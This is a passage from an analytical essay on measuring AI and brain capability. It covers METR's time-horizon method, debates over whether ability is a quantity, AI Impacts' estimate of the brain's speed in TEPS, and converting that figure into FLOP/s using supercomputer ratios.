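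*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to construct a scale with a true zero. The exam consists of sequences to continue, and a fixed language model serves as a reference for their difficulty. The difficulty is the number of bits in the shortest hint that gets the reference model to the right continuation, plus a term for the length of the model's working. Each additional bit doubles the work that a systematic search for the answer might need. The ratings predict results fairly well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and the accuracy of twelve models across 51 items.

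However, the scale depends on what the reference model has learned. Two of the ten highest-rated items needed hints that spelled out whole lists, and the six strongest models solved one on 61 percent of attempts and the other on 78 percent. It is also unclear how a ratio of bits relates to ability, since a 200-bit item has twice the bits of a 100-bit item but could take 2^100 times as much searching.

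### Minutes of human work

METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports results in a familiar unit, time, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The group pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

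METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. Because β differs between models, one model can have twice another's horizon at 50 percent and some other multiple of it at 80 percent.

Minutes have a true zero, so "twice the time horizon" is meaningful once the success rate is fixed. But these are minutes of human work. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled newcomer to the project two hours. The model doesn't necessarily run for that long, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than a person. Reading ages are similar. A reading age of ten is twice a reading age of five, but that doesn't mean a child with the higher reading age reads twice as well.

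*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives direct evidence that equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. It reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating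 a computer by sight, so a horizon is specific to a type of task.

The unit does help with measuring growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long. In scale theory this is a change of unit, which leaves the ratios between horizons, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

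The scale is weakest for the longest tasks. METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. If nobody has done a task, its length in minutes is a forecast of how long a person would take.

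Using a familiar unit also doesn't settle which horizon to measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human results to define a model's horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which it is more reliable than people. These horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. The method also gave one Claude model a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. According to a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

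### Is ability a quantity at all?

All these scales are based on the assumption that ability is a quantity. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, accuses psychologists of making this assumption about mental attributes without ever seriously testing it. The levels of a quantity can be added as well as ranked. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, and for any two unequal lengths there is a third that makes up the difference. Psychologists can often explain why one problem is harder than another, but they can't say what would make a problem require exactly twice as much ability. Michell thinks they have been able to ignore this because Stevens defined measurement so loosely, as assigning numerals according to rules.

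Michell also objects to the way item response models obtain equal steps. If nothing except ability affected the results, everyone would solve every problem up to their own level and fail all the harder ones, so each success rate would be 0 or 100 percent. The results would rank people and problems but give no distances between them. The distances in the Rasch model come entirely from lucky successes and careless mistakes. In other sciences, better-controlled observations make a measurement more precise, but here they would eliminate the distances being measured.

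METR's data contain a hint of this problem. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what looks like chance in METR's curve therefore comes from stable differences between tasks, which the time people take doesn't capture.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answer that researchers do test item response models and regularly reject them for fitting badly. Such a test checks the assumption of quantity together with others, such as that the questions measure a single ability, but no science tests its hypotheses in isolation. They also defend including chance in the models, because real answers contain error and hardly any psychological test fits a model without chance. Michell replied in 2008 that a good fit proves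 little when test-makers have thrown out the questions that didn't fit. That is a strong objection to scales built this way, though a model that fits an unselected set of questions would be better evidence.

Michell favours more direct tests, known as cancellation conditions, which use only the order of success rates. Suppose AI model A does at least as well on question 2 as model B does on question 1, and B does at least as well on question 3 as model C does on question 2. If success depends on ability minus difficulty, A must then do at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 1, because adding the first two inequalities gives the third. Repeated violations would count against equal steps, but they wouldn't prove that ability isn't a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that a question may mislead more able test-takers into looking for a more complicated answer. The test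 requires a success rate for each test-taker on each question. This is easier to get from a language model than from a person, because each of the model's attempts can start with no memory of earlier ones.

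## Giving the brain a score on a computer benchmark

In 2015 AI Impacts estimated the speed of the human brain in TEPS. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) presented the estimate as an answer to how large a computer must be to be "as powerful" as a human brain. Grace acknowledged that nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, and proposed comparing the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second with the scores of supercomputers.

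### From synapses to TEPS

The estimate is a single multiplication:

brain TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse

AI Impacts used the average firing rate of neurons in place of the rate at which spikes arrive at a typical synapse, which has been too hard to determine. For comparison, it used Sequoia, which then led the Graph 500 list with 23,751 billion TEPS, or about 2.4 × 10^13. The last row of the table adds the H100 cluster that led the list in November 2025, with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS.

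| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 2 |
| Brain TEPS | 0.18 × 10^14 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Brain as a multiple of Sequoia | 0.8 | 27 |
| Brain as a multiple of the H100 cluster | 0.04 | 1.6 |

Grace concluded that the brain's performance in TEPS was between one and thirty times that of the best supercomputer. Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate, for which the high estimate is twenty times the low one. The two synapse counts differ by less than a factor of two, so a more accurate count would hardly narrow the range.

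### Why count communication

AI Impacts preferred TEPS to FLOP/s partly because it suspected that communication limits what a brain can do. In large computers, moving data often takes more resources than calculating with it. The problem grows with size, because the number of connections needed to keep processors in quick contact rises faster than the number of processors. The brain is also a very large network, and AI Impacts calculated from a published breakdown of its energy use that at least 10 percent goes to communication. It thought the true share could be much higher.

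High energy use is only weak evidence of a bottleneck, though. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records the views of Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, on the brain's computing power. He pointed out that evolution had to divide energy and space between communication and computation, as chip designers do. If evolution divided them well, a little more energy would do about as much good in communication as in computation, and neither would be the bottleneck.

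Convenience was another reason. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and researchers can estimate how much information a spike contains. Counting the brain's operations is harder, because nobody knows in enough detail how it represents its calculations. AI Impacts also wanted a figure that was fairly independent of earlier estimates in operations per second, so that each could be used to check the other.

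AI Impacts expected special-purpose hardware to speed up communication much less than calculation, which would make TEPS a steadier basis for forecasts. It had not investigated this, and the H100 result gives reason to doubt it. NVIDIA reports that the H100 cluster had three times the performance per dollar of a comparable system with about nine times as many nodes, after NVIDIA's engineers rewrote the software so that the chips could exchange messages directly.

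### Treating a spike as an edge traversal

The estimate assumes that a computer can reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse by following one edge of a graph. The assumption might fail if a spike carried much more information than an edge traversal. As Open Philanthropy describes it, Christiano estimates the information in a spike by counting the moments at which it could have occurred. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, there are 1,000 possible moments, and the spike carries log2(1000), or about 10 bits. If timing mattered to the nearest microsecond, the spike would still carry only about 20 bits.

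One researcher at AI Impacts expected any correction for information to be less than about a factor of two. The correction could even go in the opposite direction, because a program that sends a message along an edge usually has to identify a vertex, and Bader and colleagues require at least 48 bits for each vertex number.

The two events also have different effects. When a search program follows an edge, it checks whether it has already reached the vertex at the far end and, if it hasn't, records a parent. A spike's effect varies from synapse to synapse, so a simulation has to look up the synapse's strength and add it to the receiving neuron's running total, which is only a little more work per edge. The more important difference is that a second spike to reach a neuron adds to the effect of the first, whereas reaching a vertex a second time in a search is redundant.

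AI Impacts left out communication inside neurons, such as signals travelling along dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. It acknowledged that this might make its figure too low. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that communication and computation become hard to distinguish at such short distances, and that even a multiplication is in some sense mostly communication. He expected the brain's other channels, such as chemicals that influence many neurons at once, to carry less than axons do, because the brain would be unlikely to devote so many resources to axons if it had something better. Leaving out communication inside neurons is at least consistent with the benchmark, which doesn't count data that moves around inside a processor.

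Using the average firing rate of neurons in place of that of synapses could overestimate or underestimate the synaptic rate. In a network of two neurons, one might fire 0.1 times a second and the other 1.9 times, for an average of once a second. If the slow neuron has 9,000 outgoing synapses and the fast one has 1,000, the average synapse carries 0.28 spikes a second. If the fast neuron has the 9,000, the average is 1.72. The substitution is accurate only if neurons with many synapses fire about as often as neurons with few, which AI Impacts assumed without evidence either way.

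### Edges that the program never follows

The average neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 links, while the average vertex in the benchmark has 32. AI Impacts argued that this should make little difference, because the time a breadth-first search takes depends on the total number of edges, not on how many meet at each vertex. It suggested that ten linked vertices with ten links each are much like one vertex with around ninety. It allowed for a small effect because edges take longer to specify in a bigger graph. This effect is tiny, since numbering each edge in Sequoia's graph takes 45 bits and numbering each synapse in the brain would take 48 or 49.

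This argument would be sound if the computer had to send information across every edge, which is how AI Impacts describes the benchmark. But the rules let programmers choose their search method, and the fastest programs skip most of the edges.

They can do so because, for much of a search, most edges lead to vertices that the program has already reached. *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (2017) explains the technique. The program starts by working outwards from the search key. Once the latest batch of reached vertices makes up a large part of the graph, the program switches to the unreached vertices. It checks each one's neighbours until it finds one in the latest batch, then records that neighbour as the parent and skips the vertex's remaining links. Near the end, when the batches are small again, it returns to working outwards.

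The ignored edges still count towards the score. Kogge (2016), in *The BFS Kernel*, estimates that the technique can cut the number of edges a program follows by up to a factor of ten. Green (2021), in *ButterFly BFS*, objects that the reported score represents neither the edges traversed nor the memory accesses, since a program can avoid 90 percent of the edges.

A brain simulation can't take this shortcut, because any spike that reaches a neuron may affect whether that neuron fires. The brain's figure counts every signal, but the computer's also includes edges that carried none. Kogge describes a program that changes direction in this way on a Blue Gene/Q, the same type of machine as Sequoia. If Sequoia skipped 90 percent of the edges in its record run, it followed about 2.4 trillion edges a second. The brain's count would then be 8 to 270 times Sequoia's, instead of 0.8 to 27 times.

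The number of links per vertex does affect the score, because it affects how many edges the program can skip. *Accelerating Direction-Optimized Breadth First Search on Hybrid Architectures* (2015) reports that the saving is largest for vertices with many links. Suppose half of an unreached vertex's neighbours are in the latest batch. The program will find one of them after about two checks on average, whether the vertex has 32 links or 5,000. Since each edge has two ends, the vertex with 32 links accounts for 16 edges in the score, and the one with 5,000 accounts for 2,500. A computer might therefore score much higher on a graph with as many links per vertex as the brain has, if the graph fitted into memory. The comparison with ten linked vertices fails for the same reason, since the program has to find ten parents for them but only one for the single large vertex.

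The shortcut's benefit also depends on how the links are arranged. Green explains that it works best when a search reaches most of the graph in two or three steps, as it does on the graphs that Graph 500 generates, and that networks which take many steps to cross benefit less. The brain's connections may well be more local than the benchmark's, so the shortcut would help less. But local connections also make each edge faster to follow, because the computer can store neighbours close together, and AI Impacts thought that random graphs were a particularly hard case. Christiano's rough figures, in his discussions with Open Philanthropy, put the brain's short-distance traffic at 10^11 bytes a second and its traffic across the whole brain at 10^9. If they are right, about 99 percent of the traffic is local, and a Graph 500 score doesn't show how a machine would perform with that pattern.

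The size of the graph relative to the machine can greatly affect the score. Kogge lists two Blue Gene/Q runs on graphs with 69 billion vertices. A machine with 4,096 nodes scored 1,427 billion TEPS, or 0.35 billion per node. A machine with 64 nodes, each holding 64 times as many vertices, scored 0.6 billion TEPS, or about 0.009 billion per node. The scores per node differ by a factor of 37, although the runs took place in different years and may have used different programs.

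### Speed on a task and a count of activity

Better data on firing rates and wiring would fix some of these problems, but would not make the brain's figure a benchmark score. In Graph 500, a computer solves a set problem, a checker confirms the answer, and the score is the size of the problem divided by the time taken. The brain's figure is a count of activity inside the brain during everyday life, with no set problem to solve or answer to check.

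If programmers find a way to search a graph in half the steps, and so in half the time, the computer's score doubles, but if a person learns to do a piece of thinking with half the spikes, the brain's figure falls. A supercomputer also keeps its score when it is switched off for maintenance, because the score describes what the machine can do, whereas the brain's figure depends on the current activity of its neurons.

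The TEPS count fails as a measure of mental ability because it doesn't separate useful signals from useless ones. During an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire together at abnormally high rates, so the number of signals crossing synapses can rise while the person loses the ability to speak or reason. Wasteful activity can also make the count high.

AI Impacts acknowledged part of the difference, noting that a computer with a given TEPS score can represent many different graphs and send signals through them, while nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly. Giving someone a small graph and a pencil would produce the nearest thing to a real score. A careful person might follow one edge a second, for a score of 1 TEPS, which is about 10^13 times lower than the bottom of the estimated range. This score follows from the benchmark's definition, but it would be an absurd measure of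 the brain's power.

People make a similar comparison between the clock speed of a processor and the firing rate of neurons. Because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and synapses fire 1 to 100 times, they often conclude that AI must think many orders of magnitude faster than people do. Erdil (2024) calls this way of thinking about cognitive speed quite misleading in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. One reader extended the criticism to FLOP/s in the comments, writing that the figure describes something a user can get out of a computer, but that estimates for the brain use it to describe what the system is doing internally.

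Another participant asked whether the objection would still apply to a future chip that, like the brain, could run only one particular neural network. Such a chip could not run Linpack or Graph 500, but engineers would still quote its FLOP/s because they would have a circuit diagram showing which signals make up a multiplication. The brain's inability to run the benchmark therefore does not by itself rule out giving it a score. The problem is that neuroscientists have no equivalent diagram showing which of the brain's events to count as one step.

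### Christiano's calibration test

According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano proposed testing a FLOP-counting rule on digital machines before applying it to the brain. The rule should count one FLOP for each FLOP the machine performs. His example is the V100, an NVIDIA chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. A rule that gives some other figure for the V100 can't be trusted on a brain, for which nobody knows the right answer.

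Counting every transistor switch would fail the test. The V100 has about 21 billion transistors, and its clock ticks about 1.5 billion times a second. Even if only 1 percent of the transistors switched at each tick, the count would be about 3 × 10^17 a second, roughly three thousand times the correct figure. Each switch is a physical event that the chip needs in order to calculate, but a single multiplication takes a great many of them.

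Christiano framed the test in terms of FLOP, but it works equally well for TEPS because hundreds of computers have known TEPS scores. AI Impacts scored the brain by counting the signals that cross the edges of a network each second. Applying this rule to a computer requires choosing a network, and one candidate is the physical network of transistors and wires. If signals travel along the wires of an H100 only as often as the transistors switch in the V100 example, the rule gives a figure about six million times higher than the H100 cluster's actual score of about 5 × 10^10 TEPS per chip.

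The other candidate is the graph stored in the computer's memory. Counting the edges that the program actually follows gives between 10% and 100% of the official score. That range would be tolerable, since the brain estimate already spans a factor of 36, but this version of the rule works only during a graph search. When the machine is forecasting the weather, the program may not be following the edges of any graph. In that case the rule gives zero, although the machine's TEPS score has not changed.

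AI Impacts treats synapses like the edges of a stored graph, although they are physical connections, as wires are. That may be right, but if each meaningful step in the brain takes thousands of spikes at thousands of synapses, as a multiplication takes thousands of transistor switches, the count would greatly overstate the brain's useful communication. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that people can describe a digital computer at many levels, from transistors through logic gates and arithmetic units to whole functions in a program. Nobody yet knows where a spike at a synapse belongs among the corresponding levels for the brain.

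Researchers could run a fairer test on computers that simulate networks of spiking neurons. They would count the spikes delivered to simulated synapses each second and compare that rate with the same machine's Graph 500 score. If the ratio were similar across many machines and networks, researchers would have some basis for placing the brain's count on the Graph 500 scale. If it varied by a factor of a hundred, the scale would be of little use.

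### What a simulation would need

AI Impacts also interpreted its figure more modestly, in a way that avoids most of these objections. A computer that simulated the brain in enough detail to include neural connections and firing would have to pass at least this many signals each second. Christiano made the same point to Open Philanthropy, saying that nobody could simulate the brain without simulating its internal communication. The difference between a task and a count of activity doesn't matter here, because the simulation's task is to reproduce the activity.

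A simulation that runs at the speed of a real brain and delivers every spike to every synapse must make 18 trillion to 640 trillion deliveries a second, if the estimates of synapse numbers and firing rates are right. This requirement is the same whether a spike is a basic step of thought or a small part of one. Including communication inside neurons could only increase the total, so the estimate still works as a minimum, but the range is so wide that only the lower figure is safe to use as one.

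The bound applies to deliveries, and a Graph 500 score is a poor guide to whether a computer can meet it. A computer that scores 100 trillion TEPS by skipping 90 percent of the edges follows only 10 trillion a second, which is too few. A computer with a lower score might still meet the bound, because the brain's connections are probably more local than the benchmark's, and because a simulation can go through its synapses in a fixed order instead of jumping around in memory. Timing a simulation of a small piece of brain would be more informative than either computer's score.

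The bound also applies only to programs that imitate the brain spike by spike. A computer below it might still match human thinking by other means, just as a pocket calculator multiplies without imitating neurons.

Meeting the bound doesn't show that a computer can match the brain, either. AI Impacts wrote that existing hardware could probably already perform at the level of a brain, or at least at a thirtieth of that level, if communication is a major bottleneck both for brains and for computers that replicate what they do. Grace's forecast of when human-level AI would become affordable has a similar condition, that human-level TEPS are enough. Both conclusions depend heavily on these conditions, because a machine with fast enough communication also needs enough memory and arithmetic, and a program that uses them.

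## Converting TEPS into FLOP/s with a ratio taken from supercomputers

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power are in FLOP/s, so comparing a TEPS figure with them requires converting it first. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts it with a ratio taken from supercomputers, assuming that brains have the same ratio. It adds, "We have not investigated how similar this ratio is likely to be."

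A borrowed ratio is a conversion rate observed in one class of systems and applied to a system outside that class. Borrowing a ratio can work well. For example, a surveyor can find the height of a tree by standing a one-metre stick beside it and measuring both shadows. If the stick's shadow is two metres long and the tree's is thirty, the tree is fifteen metres tall. This method is reliable because sunlight reaches the stick and the tree at the same angle. Whether the brain's FLOP/s figure is similarly reliable depends on how steady the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS is among computers, and on whether anything would make a brain share it.

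### The calculation

AI Impacts took the eight highest-scoring machines on the Graph 500 list, all of which also had Linpack scores on the Top 500 list, and divided one score by the other. The median was 1.9 GTEPS (billion TEPS) per TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s), and the mean was 1.7. All eight machines came out at roughly 1 to 2. The conversion is then

brain FLOP/s = brain TEPS ÷ TEPS per FLOP/s

AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain, 18,000 GTEPS, converts to about 9,500 TFLOP/s, and its high estimate, 640,000 GTEPS, converts to about 337,000 TFLOP/s. These are the ends of the published range, 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The text gives the ratio as 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, but the calculation uses 1.9. Using 1.7 would raise both ends by 12 percent, which is small compared with the factor of 36 between them.

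The inverse of the ratio is about 530 FLOP per edge, which means that a machine running Linpack could do about 530 floating-point operations in the time it takes to follow one edge in a graph search. Following the edge doesn't itself require those operations, since a graph search uses no floating-point arithmetic. The conversion therefore counts each spike at each synapse as 530 operations, a number that isn't based on anything known about neurons.

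The TEPS estimate can be used securely only as a minimum for a computer that simulates the brain spike by spike, and the conversion also removes that use. Such a simulation has to add each arriving spike to the receiving neuron's total, which takes at least one operation per delivery, or 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the low estimate. The converted figure is about 500 times higher, but it is a guess about the brain based on typical hardware, and a simulation might need less.

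### The eight machines

AI Impacts names the five of the eight machines for which it could find prices. Three of them, Sequoia, Mira and Blue Joule, are IBM Blue Gene/Q computers, a design that AI Impacts notes dominated the top of the list. Every Blue Gene/Q has the same balance of processors, memory and network, so similar ratios among them are weak evidence that computers in general share a ratio.

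Some of the results may not be separate measurements. Graph 500 lists Blue Joule and four other Blue Gene/Qs, in Britain, France and Australia, with the same score of 1,427 GTEPS and graph construction time of 1,348 seconds. Five separate runs would be unlikely to match to the second, so the owners probably submitted one result for all five machines.

Identical hardware can also produce different ratios. Seven Blue Gene/Qs on the list have 2,048 nodes and 32,768 cores each. Six scored 769 GTEPS, while the seventh, Cetus at Argonne National Laboratory, scored 1,384 on a graph half the size. All seven have the same processors and network and should do about equally well on Linpack, so Cetus's ratio must be about 1.8 times that of the others. That difference is nearly as large as the full spread AI Impacts found among its eight machines.

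The sample looks consistent partly because of a correction. Many computers use only some of their cores for Graph 500 but all of them for Linpack, so AI Impacts reduced each Linpack score in proportion. This changes the ratio by at most a factor of two for most of the named machines, but by a factor of about 17 for Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that used only 6 percent of its cores for Graph 500. The ratios below, for three of the machines, use the Linpack scores in MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings from Japan's science ministry.

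| Machine | GTEPS | Linpack (TFLOP/s) | Ratio before correction | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 23,751 | 16,300 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| K computer | 19,585 | 10,500 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | 33,800 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

Without the correction, Tianhe-2's ratio would be about a thirtieth of the median, and the eight machines would not look consistent. The correction assumes that Tianhe-2 would have scored sixteen times as much with sixteen times as many cores. Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q, has 24 times as many nodes as the Blue Gene/Qs that scored 1,427 GTEPS, but it scored only 17 times as much, about 30 percent less than proportional scaling would give. The same shortfall would leave Tianhe-2's ratio at about 0.7. Tianhe-2 might have lost more, since Blue Gene/Q has a network designed for large runs, and the Tianhe-2 team may have stopped at 6 percent of the cores because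 its program didn't work well on more.

AI Impacts recognised that choosing machines from the top of the Graph 500 list might bias the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s. The bias would be upwards, because these machines were selected for high TEPS, the numerator. AI Impacts also found a roughly similar ratio in a graphics processor outside the sample, at about 1 GTEPS per TFLOP/s.

### The ratio on newer machines

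Three machines near the top of both lists have published scores from which the ratio can be recalculated. The Linpack and mixed-precision scores below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the summary of its June list. TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading machines were unchanged in November. The TEPS scores come from the June 2025 Graph 500 list. Fugaku and Frontier used about 96 percent of their cores for Graph 500, so AI Impacts' correction would barely affect them. It can't be applied to Aurora, which has 9 million cores on one list and 51 million on the other, evidently because the two lists count cores differently. The table therefore omits the correction. Its last two columns show what each machine's ratio would imply for the brain.

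| Machine | GTEPS | GTEPS per TFLOP/s, 64-bit | GTEPS per TFLOP/s, mixed precision | Brain at the 64-bit ratio (10^16 FLOP/s) | Brain at the mixed-precision ratio (10^16 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the original eight | – | 1.9 | – | 0.9–34 | – |
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 3.9–140 | 18–630 |
| Aurora | 69,373 | 0.069 | 0.0060 | 26–930 | 300–11,000 |
| Frontier | 29,655 | 0.022 | 0.0026 | 82–2,900 | 690–25,000 |

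At 64 bits, the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s is 4 times lower than the old median on Fugaku, 28 times lower on Aurora and 87 times lower on Frontier. In mixed precision, it is between 19 and 730 times lower. Using these ratios would raise the brain's estimated FLOP/s by the same factors, even though the brain has not changed since 2015.

LineShine, the Linpack leader, probably falls between Fugaku and Aurora on the low side of this range. MEXT reports that it placed second on the June 2026 Graph 500 list but doesn't give its score. If the machines above and below it kept their earlier results, it scored between 204,000 and 410,000 GTEPS, which gives a 64-bit ratio of 0.09 to 0.19. At the 2015 ratio, it would have scored about 4.2 million GTEPS.

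The ratio has not fallen on every machine. The H100 cluster that leads the Graph 500 list has no Linpack score, but Eagle, a Microsoft machine built from the same chips, does. If the cluster's cores do as well on Linpack as Eagle's, its ratio is about 1.2, inside the range AI Impacts found. The same method gives much lower ratios for other H100 machines, with 0.30 for NVIDIA's Eos and 0.09 for MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which uses a version of the chip with less memory. An earlier run on the leading cluster, with half as many nodes, gives 0.77.

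Software and networks account for much of this fourteenfold spread. NVIDIA says the largest graph problems had stayed on ordinary processors until its engineers rewrote the program for graphics chips. Aurora and Frontier both ran programs derived from Fugaku's, and Fugaku has no graphics chips. If those programs left the graphics chips mostly idle, Frontier's ratio compares the TEPS of its ordinary processors with the FLOP/s of its graphics chips.

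The ratio can change even on a single machine. The K computer later scored 31,302 GTEPS, according to Graph 500, and this score raises its corrected ratio from 2.0 to 3.2. Fugaku's score roughly doubled between the list that Graph500 (2020) announced and November 2024, and Fujitsu reports that the last increase was 38,038 GTEPS. Its ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.38 to 0.46 while its Linpack score stayed the same. Part of the last increase came from using a larger graph, which allows more efficient parallel work. According to Fixstars, the team also searched for random seeds (the starting values of the random number generator) that gave good performance.

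Ranked from highest to lowest TEPS, the four machines are the H100 cluster, Fugaku, Aurora and Frontier. Their Linpack ranking, which uses an estimate for the H100 cluster, is exactly the reverse. The machine with the highest TEPS is therefore the slowest of the four at arithmetic.

### Christiano's case for converting

Paul Christiano defended a more general version of the method in discussions that Open Philanthropy recorded. If communication and computation are related in a known way, an estimate of one yields an estimate of the other. He gave two reasons to expect such a relation.

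One argument concerns two computers that are about equal in communication, when nobody can measure anything else about them. Christiano's median guess would be that they are also about equal in computation, since it would be odd to have a strong view about which is better. This is reasonable, but it gives only the middle of a range, not its width. The four machines above all have TEPS scores within the range estimated for the brain, and their Linpack scores run from about 0.3 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By this argument, the median estimate for the brain would be around 10^18 FLOP/s, which is above the top of AI Impacts' converted range.

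Christiano's other reason is that evolution, like a chip designer, had to divide a budget of energy and space between communication and computation. He argued that when two things are useful mainly in combination, an even split is sensible under a wide range of assumptions. A designer who devotes half the budget to communication gets at least half the benefit that communication could provide. Cutting communication's share to a quarter would increase the budget for computation by only 50 percent.

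An even split of the budget doesn't fix the ratio between operations and messages, however. If energy is the budget, then

operations per message = (energy spent on computation ÷ energy spent on communication) × (energy per message ÷ energy per operation)

An even split of energy between computation and communication makes the first term equal to 1. The second term depends on the technology. If sending a message takes 500 times as much energy as an operation, a machine with an even split does 500 operations per message. If a new chip cuts the energy per operation to a tenth, that number rises to 5,000. An equally well-designed brain and supercomputer would therefore have the same ratio only if the energy per message, relative to the energy per operation, were the same in cells as in silicon. The brain's split may also be uneven. AI Impacts could attribute only 10 percent of the brain's energy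 to communication with any confidence, and if that were the true share and computation took the rest, the first term would be 9.

Christiano raised a similar complication. Traditional processors did less computation per unit of communication than the graphics processors now used for AI, partly because software is easier to write when a program can use anything in memory, wherever it is stored. Applying the older processors' ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate of its computation. He thought current supercomputers were a better guide because they spend more similar amounts of energy on computation and communication. The newer results support his concern more than his solution, because the ratio varies more among recent supercomputers than it did among the eight older ones.

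He also had an answer for the case in which cells do arithmetic using very few resources. If extra computation adds less and less to performance while communication stays fixed, engineers could match the brain's overall performance with less computation and more communication. That may be right, but it supports comparing communication directly, without converting it into FLOP/s.

### The comparison with a V100

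Christiano applied the method to the V100 chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s, and compared its communication with the brain's at two distances. The V100 exchanges about 10^12 bytes a second with its own memory, ten times his estimate for the brain's short-distance traffic, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million neighbours. It exchanges 3 × 10^11 bytes a second with the outside, 300 times his estimate for traffic across the whole brain. He said that if people knew nothing else about the brain, this might suggest that its computing capacity was less than a V100's, or at least comparable.

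Using the same general method, Christiano estimates 10^14 FLOP/s or less and AI Impacts estimates between 0.9 and 33.7 × 10^16, roughly 100 to 3,000 times as much. Christiano's estimate would have been lower if he had used the V100's exact ratios. The chip performs 100 FLOP per byte at short distance, which would give the brain 10^13 FLOP/s, and about 330 at long distance, which would give 3 × 10^11. He claimed only rough comparability, which is wise because these two figures for the brain differ by a factor of about 30.

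Most of the gap between Christiano's estimate and AI Impacts' comes from how they count a spike. Christiano counts the information that travels along an axon, about 10 bits per spike, however many synapses the axon reaches. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second, the total is 10^12 bits, or about 10^11 bytes, per second, which matches his short-distance figure. AI Impacts counts the spike again at every synapse. At the same firing rate, its synapse numbers give 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 deliveries a second. If each delivery counted as 10 bits, the total would be 2 to 4 × 10^14 bytes a second. At the V100's ratio of 100 FLOP per byte, that would be 2 to 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within AI Impacts' range.

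Christiano's count is better for describing the brain, and AI Impacts' is better for judging what a simulation would require of a chip. A spike that reaches 2,000 synapses carries the same 10 bits to all of them, so counting it 2,000 times exaggerates how much information the brain moves. But a computer that simulates the brain also needs the strength of each synapse. A V100 has to fetch these strengths from memory, using the same bandwidth that Christiano compares, whereas in the brain they are already at the synapses. A clever program might reduce this memory traffic by using each strength several times per fetch.

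### When a borrowed ratio is safe

A surveyor can estimate a tree's height from its shadow by using the height-to-shadow ratio of a stick. This method meets three conditions that converting the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s does not. The ratio is the same for every upright object nearby, the angle of the sun explains why, and the estimate can be checked by measuring the tree directly.

The ratio between TEPS and FLOP/s is not stable even among supercomputers, which is the easiest condition to check. The 64-bit ratios of the H100 cluster and Frontier differ by a factor of more than 50. A ratio that varies this much among supercomputers should not be used to convert a brain's TEPS into FLOP/s. AI Impacts could not have known about this variation in 2015, but all five of the machines it names came into service within about two years of each other, so its sample contained no evidence about change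 over time.

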